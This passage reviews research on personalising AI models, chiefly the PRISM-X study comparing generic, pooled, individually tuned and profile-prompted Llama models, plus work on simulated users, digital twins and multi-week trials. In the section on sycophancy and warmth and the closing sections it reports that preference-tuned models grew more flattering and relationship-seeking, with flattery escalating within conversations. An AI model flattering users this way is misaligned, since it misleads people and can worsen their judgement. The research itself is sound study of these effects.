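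The methods also used different information. PersonaJudge's models read the text of a person's judgements and, in half of the conditions, their explanations. The models could interpret this text using what they had learned about people, while RBD had to find a pattern in frozen numerical summaries. Explanations can't fully account for the difference in results, because a person's own examples worked better than other people's even when the examples included only judgements. The annotators in PersonaJudge were also applying a given standard, such as harmlessness, and may differ in how they apply it without wanting different answers from their own assistants.

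RBD's results could hide a real effect of knowing the user if people agree on most pairs. Suppose taste decides 10% of pairs, and knowing the user raises accuracy on those pairs from 50% to 60%. Overall accuracy would rise by one point, which RBD's main test should have detected. If taste decided only 2% of pairs, the gain would be 0.2 points, about as large as the variation between repeated fits. Two percent seems low for a dataset designed to offer varied answers, but Eldagla and colleagues did not measure the share.

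PersonalRewardBench keeps only contested pairs to avoid this dilution, yet personal information still did not reliably improve a strong pooled model. But its filter relies on disagreement between language models. Community Alignment's 2,582 shared prompts would allow a better test, because researchers could select pairs on which people disagree. They could then check whether a person's own history, including their written explanations, predicts their choices better than someone else's history does.

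## An experiment with returning users: PRISM-X

Recorded choices can show whether a model predicts what someone prefers, but not whether that person would like the answers a personalised model writes. PRISM-X, published by Kirk and colleagues in May 2026, asked people directly. In September 2025, nearly two years after the original PRISM study, 530 of its 1,500 participants returned to talk to four models without knowing which was which. One had learned from the participant's own choices in 2023.

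The returning participants came from 52 countries and resembled the original group in age, gender, ethnicity and education. They may still have been more enthusiastic about chatbots than the 970 who did not return.

### Four models and four conversations

Three of the models were versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and so was half of the fourth:

- **Generic.** The model as its developer, Meta, released it.
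- **Pooled.** The same model after ordinary DPO on the PRISM participants' combined choices.
- **Individual.** The same model after P-DPO, Li and colleagues' method, which adds a learned embedding for each user.
- **Prompted.** A model with information about the participant in its system prompt.

Each participant was randomly assigned one of four versions of the prompted model. The versions used either the 8B model or the larger Llama 3.1 70B, with a prompt containing either the participant's demographics alone or a fuller profile. The fuller profile added the participant's own 2023 instructions for an ideal assistant and GPT-4o's summary of their past choices. All the models were prompted to answer in around 50 words.

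Each participant completed four rounds. Three used PRISM's original subjects (the participant's own choice, personal values and local controversies). The fourth covered emotional wellbeing, which was new, to test whether the training helps with a different kind of subject.

Each round began with one opening message, which all four models answered. The participant picked the answer they liked best and the one that felt most personalised. They then talked to the four models side by side for at least two minutes, ranked them, and rated each from 0 to 100 on how much they liked it, how engaging it was and how well it seemed to know their preferences.

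Finally, participants stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each model, up to $10. Under the rules, a successful bidder would pay the researchers' cost price instead of their own bid, so they could not gain by bidding more or less than the subscription was worth to them. The researchers never supplied subscriptions and explained this afterwards.

### What the participants preferred

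The last three columns compare each model with the generic one:

| Model | Favourite opening answer | Rating after the conversation | Seemed to know the participant | Weekly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 31.8% | +5.8 | +7.0 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | +5.5 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | −3.9 | −$0.22 |

Preference training on choices users had made two years earlier clearly helped. Both tuned models beat the generic one on every measure here, and their advantage in preference was about as large for emotional wellbeing as for the other subjects. Most of the improvement came from training on everyone's choices, since the pooled model achieved three-quarters of the individual model's gain in ratings.

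The fourth column shows that people are poor at telling whether a model is tailored to them. The prompted model was the only one given a written description of the participant, yet it scored lowest. The pooled model scored well despite having no information about them. In 79% of rounds, the opening answer that felt most personalised was also the participant's favourite, so people may have felt better understood by answers they liked.

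Ratings and bids favoured the same model 72% of the time, but participants' stated preferences matched behavioural signs, such as which model they wrote to first, only 30% to 39% of the time.

### The gain from knowing the individual

The individual model's average rating was 1.46 points higher than the pooled model's, about a fifteenth of the typical variation in one person's ratings. The difference was statistically significant, but it depends heavily on how the analysis treats technical faults.

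In about 7% of conversations, a model at some point returned an error message instead of an answer. A fault on the first turn lowered that model's rating by about 56 points, and the pooled model had more faults than the others. Kirk and colleagues tried six ways of handling the problem, which give these gaps between the individual and pooled models:

| Treatment of faults | Individual model's lead in rating |
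|---|---|
| Ignore them | 4.0 |
| Adjust for any fault with a single term | 2.9 |
| Adjust separately for first-turn and later faults (main analysis) | 1.5 |
| Drop the faulty conversations | 0.9 |
| Drop every round that contained a fault | 0.7 |
| Drop every participant who met a fault | 0.4 |

The lead over the generic model barely changes across these analyses, so the general benefit of preference training is well supported. The benefit of individual tuning is not well supported, since the last three figures are indistinguishable from zero with a margin of error of about 1.4 points. Dropping only the faulty conversations also leaves a small bias, because participants rated a working model 1.7 points higher for each competitor that failed on its first turn.

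The opening choices are less sensitive to faults. Among people who chose one of the two tuned models, 53% chose the individual one. This difference was just significant before correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.045) and just missed significance afterwards (p = 0.054). By the end of the conversation, people ranked the individual model above the pooled one about 51% of the time (confidence interval 49% to 53%).

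The individual model won 59% of these comparisons against the generic model. Without a pooled model, that whole advantage would have looked like the effect of personalisation. PReF's 67% win rate with volunteers and FSPO's 70% with real people don't conflict with PRISM-X, because both tests compared tailored answers with untailored ones.

PRISM-X does not report an other-user control, in which each participant would get a model with someone else's embedding or with the generic embedding that P-DPO learns for users not seen in training. The individual model has a different training objective from the pooled one and extra inputs, either of which might improve its answers for everyone. Even its small lead in opening choices may therefore not come from adapting to the individual user.

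The experiment may also understate what individual tuning can do. PRISM has a median of only 19 comparisons per person. Kirk and colleagues also suggest that the pooled model may have become partly personalised, because people who raise the same topics often share preferences about the answers. If participants returned to their old topics, the pooled model could use those topics to predict their preferences.

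The training settings may matter too. Both tuned models were trained with a β of 0.5, which penalizes moving away from the generic model more strongly than the 0.01 to 0.1 that developers usually choose. With that setting, a pooled model in the earlier example of a 70/30 split would give the majority's answer about 84% of the time instead of 99.98%. A weaker penalty might make the pooled model serve people with unusual tastes worse, leaving more for individual tuning to correct.

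### Why prompting came last

Much of the prompted model's deficit apparently came from the choice of model. Its poor result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems against Fradkin and colleagues' simulation, in which describing a user's tastes in the prompt worked best, and against commercial assistants, most of which personalise this way.

Among the four prompted versions, the kind of profile changed ratings by less than a point, but the 70B model scored 6 points lower than the 8B model. Kirk and colleagues call the differences between the four versions minimal, though the 6-point gap is larger than the one between the individual and generic models. The fitted ratings were about 58 for the prompted 8B model and about 59 for the generic 8B model, so adding a profile to the same model seems to have lowered its rating by only about a point.

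The experiment had no 70B model without a profile, so there is no way to tell whether the profile or the model itself caused the rest. The larger model may have followed the 50-word limit more closely. Participants liked longer answers, and the prompted models gave the shortest ones.

The penalty was only one point, but the profile still gave no advantage, even though it included people's own instructions. The researchers caution that they used small models and unoptimised prompts, and that prompting probably works better with leading models. PRISM-X therefore provides little evidence about how well a current commercial assistant uses the information it has about someone.

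### The effect of longer answers

Opening answers averaged 262 characters from the prompted models, 306 from the generic model and 355 from the tuned ones. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of being the favourite by 1.57. At that rate, the tuned models' extra 49 characters alone would multiply the odds by about 1.25 (1.57^0.49). The pooled model's actual advantage was a factor of 1.31, so length could account for most of it.

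Kirk and colleagues repeated their analyses with length taken into account. Each cell shows the result before and after the adjustment, compared with the generic model:

| Measure | Individual | Pooled | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of being the favourite opening answer | 1.46 → 1.14 | 1.31 → 1.02 | 0.80 → 0.98 |
| Odds of ranking first after the conversation | 1.70 → 1.19 | 1.60 → 1.19 | 0.80 → 1.00 |
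| Rating | +5.8 → +3.3 | +4.3 → +2.5 | −3.6 → −2.0 |

After adjusting for length, the individual model still leads the generic model, which they take as a sign that personalisation adds something beyond longer text. But the pooled model also keeps some of its lead over the generic model, so the comparison between the two tuned models is more relevant. Adjusting for length leaves these two with equal odds of ranking first and halves the gap in their ratings to 0.7 points. The individual model keeps its small lead over the pooled model in opening choices, where their answers were about equally long.

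Adjusting for length may remove too much, because a longer answer can contain more useful information, and a model that has learned people want more detail has learned something real about them. In the later measures, preference may also affect length, because people talk more to a model they like. The opening answers avoid this problem, since the models wrote them before the participant had reacted to anything.

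Because PRISM had the same 50-word limit, both the training and the test cover only very short answers. Someone who prefers 60 words to 50 may not prefer 1,200 to 1,000. Differences in taste may also be easier to see in long answers, which leave more room for choices about structure and content.

### Sycophancy and warmth

Preference training also changed what the models said. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score each conversation from 1 to 10 on sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery), relationship-seeking (acting as a friend rather than a tool), specificity (how concrete and tailored the answers are) and opinionatedness (how readily the model takes a position).

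The table compares the two tuned models with the other two. The third column gives the change in a participant's rating for each additional point on a trait, with length and the other traits held constant. The last column multiplies the two:

| Trait | Change with tuning | Rating points per trait point | Implied change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | 4.88 | +2.2 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 | +1.1 |
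| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | 1.11 | +0.7 |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0.0 |

Participants thus rewarded flattery and friendliness, but specificity mattered more than both combined. These are correlations, so the last column is only a rough guide to causes. For example, a participant might like an answer because it correctly confirms their view, and GPT-5.4 might score the same answer as sycophantic. The increases are also modest. The highest average sycophancy score, from the individual model, was only 3.1 out of 10.

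The mechanism is a loop in which people reward agreeable answers, training makes the model more agreeable, and people reward the new answers too. A similar loop appeared within conversations with the tuned models. When a participant became one point more sycophantic towards the model, the model's next reply was about 0.15 points more sycophantic, and a more sycophantic reply was followed by a slightly more sycophantic message from the participant.

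None of this depends on individual tuning, because the pooled model learned from the same choices. Sycophancy is therefore a reason to be cautious about training on quick judgements, whether a developer trains one model for everybody or one for each person. Individual tuning could make sycophancy worse for people who particularly enjoy flattery, but the comparison of tuned with untuned models doesn't test this.

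### Simulated participants

Kirk and colleagues also ran the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. Its prompt contained the person's demographics, their description of their values and their instructions for an ideal assistant. In one version, GPT-4o read the real participant's four conversations and then ranked the models. In the other, it received only the subject of conversation, held its own conversations with the models and then ranked them.

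To compare two rankings of four models, the researchers looked at all six pairs of models and calculated Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 6

Suppose a person ranks the models A, B, C, D and the simulated user ranks them B, A, D, C. They agree on four pairs and disagree on two, so τ is 0.33. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings −1, and random ones 0 on average. The main results were as follows:

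| Source of the predicted ranking | Average τ | Pairs in the right order | Favourite identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 0.11 | 56% | 32% |
| The same typical human ranking for everyone | 0.18 | 59% | 31% |
| GPT-4o, after reading the person's conversations | 0.22 | 61% | 40% |
| The person's own ratings | 0.57 | 79% | 69% |

The third row gives the score a program would get if it always ranked the individual model first, followed by the pooled, generic and prompted models. This score is not in the paper but follows from the win rates that the researchers fitted to the human rankings. The program uses no information about the participant, yet it orders more pairs correctly than GPT-4o does after its own conversations. When GPT-4o reads the real conversations, it orders only slightly more pairs correctly than the program,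 though it identifies the favourite more often.

For the group as a whole, the models' estimated popularity among simulated users correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with their popularity among people. A high correlation is fairly easy to get with only four models, but GPT-4o did correctly separate the tuned models from the others. Individual errors largely cancel out over 1,855 rounds, as they do when personas reproduce the overall result of a poll.

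A testbed of role-played users can therefore help developers choose between models that differ clearly in general appeal. It is much less suitable for testing personalisation, which depends on the individual judgements that the simulation got wrong. The version of GPT-4o that read the real conversations ranked the pooled model above the individual one. In Li and colleagues' earlier test, GPT-4o playing PRISM participants preferred P-DPO to ordinary DPO 62% to 66% of the time, with ties counted as wins. The figure for real participants was about 51%. PERSONA's human check could not reveal such errors because its participants were also playing assigned personas.

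#### How the simulated conversations differed

One source of error is the order in which GPT-4o sees the models. The researchers shuffled the models, so the one in each position should rank best 25% of the time. After its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the first model best in 45% of rounds and the last in 7%. People ranked the model in each position best between 23% and 29% of the time. Shuffling keeps this bias from favouring any model overall, but the bias still makes individual rankings less accurate.

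The simulated users also raised different subjects from the real ones. GPT-4o tended to raise general policy debates, such as universal basic income or remote work, while people asked about abortion, immigration to the UK and recent news. Starting GPT-4o with the participant's real opening message made its rankings no more accurate, so the choice of subject can't be the only reason they were inaccurate.

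The simulated users also wrote differently from most people. GPT-5.4 rated how natural users' messages were on a 10-point scale, and people averaged 7.3 while simulated users averaged 2.3. The simulated users flattered the models, volunteered more about themselves than people did, and often repeated details from their profiles. Their conversations were also far more alike than people's, especially on emotional wellbeing, where people's conversations varied most.

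These habits affected the models under test, which gave more opinionated, specific and sycophantic answers to simulated users. But when a simulated user became more flattering, the model became slightly less so, the opposite of the escalation seen with people. A developer who tested only with simulated users could miss that escalation.

#### Whether more information would help

GPT-4o is an old model, and its profiles were short. Other researchers have given models far more information about real people. The *Twin-2K-500* (2025) dataset contains over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions, for building "digital twins", or simulations of particular individuals. The best twins scored about 72% for accuracy on questions held back from the model. People who answered the same questions twice scored 82% against their own earlier answers.

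That looks close to the human limit, but a program can score well on such a measure without knowing much about anyone. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article. They measured accuracy by how close a twin's answer was to the person's on the response scale, and also calculated how well the twins' answers tracked differences between people:

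| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic attributes | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| The person's answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The additional answers didn't significantly change accuracy compared with demographics alone. They did improve the correlation, which matters more for personalisation, but 0.20 is still weak. Peng and colleagues studied opinions and decisions, not preferences between chatbots, so their numbers aren't directly comparable with those from PRISM-X. In both experiments, though, simulated people reproduced general tendencies much better than individual differences.

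Better simulators may narrow the gap. Kirk and colleagues point to newer methods that train a model to imitate users instead of only prompting it with a profile. They recommend that anyone using simulated users randomise the order of answers, include current news among the topics and check that the simulated messages resemble human ones.

### What people ask for, and what they will accept

Between the two studies, the share of participants using language models daily rose from 5% to 32%, and the share who had never used one fell from 19% to 2%. Their stated preferences changed much less. When shown the instructions they had written in 2023 for an ideal assistant, 92% agreed that these still represented their preferences. When invited to edit the text, 47% did, and most of the edits were small.

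The 92% figure may overstate how stable these wishes are. It is easy to agree with a statement one has already written, and people may want to appear consistent. A stricter test would have had participants write new instructions before seeing their old ones. Still, the result suggests that an assistant need not discard what a user said two years ago. The only theme that became significantly more common was personalised guidance, which 42% of participants mentioned in 2023 and 50% in 2025.

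Kirk and colleagues also asked how acceptable participants found six sources of information for personalisation. The scores average answers about usefulness, comfort and control, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Source | Acceptability |
|---|---|
| Instructions the user writes | 76 |
| The user's ratings of answers | 73 |
| Full chat history | 64 |
| Demographics | 61 |
| Psychological characteristics, such as mood or personality | 50 |
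| Physical reactions, recorded by camera | 36 |

People preferred the two active methods, in which they deliberately tell the system what they want, to the four passive ones. Chat history scored 71 for usefulness but only 58 for leaving the user in control. These results are awkward for companies whose assistants learn from past conversations by default.

The participants had just spent nearly an hour rating answers, which may have made that method seem more normal. The methods people find acceptable also don't necessarily work best. Participants found their own written instructions the most acceptable source, but the fuller profile in the prompted model, which included those instructions, did not make them like the model more.

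### Experiments that last days or weeks

PRISM-X participants gave their ratings after conversations of a few minutes, with four models on screen at once. This setup is good at revealing small differences, but most people use one assistant for months without seeing others alongside it.

In their five-day experiment on relationship advice, Akbulut and colleagues gave each participant only one chatbot. Participants whose chatbot used their survey answers or remembered earlier sessions did notice the personalisation, rating it 0.7 to 0.8 standard deviations higher than the control group did. But they found their chatbot no more useful, competent or appropriate in its responses.

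Akbulut and colleagues designed their experiment to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations, so it doesn't rule out a gain as small as the one from individual tuning in PRISM-X, which was about 0.07. Their results do suggest that people can clearly notice personalisation without getting much from it.

Personalisation initially made people less willing to take advice. After the first session, both personalised groups scored about 0.4 standard deviations below the control group, but the gap then narrowed. The memory group's chatbot had no stored information about users on the first day, so its use of personal information can't have been the cause. The researchers suggest that its instructions to personalise may have changed how it spoke.

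The model's memory of earlier sessions may also have encouraged people to reveal more. The number of personal details in participants' messages rose in every group, and rose faster in the memory group. But members of that group did not report disclosing more. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the finding needs to be replicated.

A longer trial also found little benefit from memory. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 adults in the UK talked to a version of Llama 3.1 70B every weekday for four weeks. For half the participants, the model had access to their previous conversations. This made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful they found it.

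The same trial shows that ratings from a first session can mislead. The researchers altered the model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had fallen to 4 points. The relationship-seeking versions were no more helpful at any stage, and people felt sadder when conversations with them ended. Four weeks of use brought no measurable benefit to participants' psychological or social health.

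Some of the appeal of PRISM-X's tuned models could fade in the same way, since they too were more relationship-seeking. That part is probably small, because in the rough calculation above relationship-seeking accounts for under a point of their advantage, while specificity accounts for over two. In the four-week trial, helpfulness ratings did not show the decline seen in the friendlier models' engagingness ratings, so an advantage based on useful detail might last longer.

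The harm from sycophancy may not show up in ratings at all, whether or not sycophancy loses its appeal. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic advice made people less inclined to behave considerately in conflicts with others. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a review of research on how people and AI systems affect each other over time, describes a three-week study of sycophantic chatbots and people's views of their own relationships. The review also notes that controlled trials typically last only weeks.

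These longer trials personalised their chatbots by adding information to the prompt. None compared a model trained on the user's own choices with one trained on everyone's choices, so the PRISM-X result on that question is still based on conversations lasting a few minutes.
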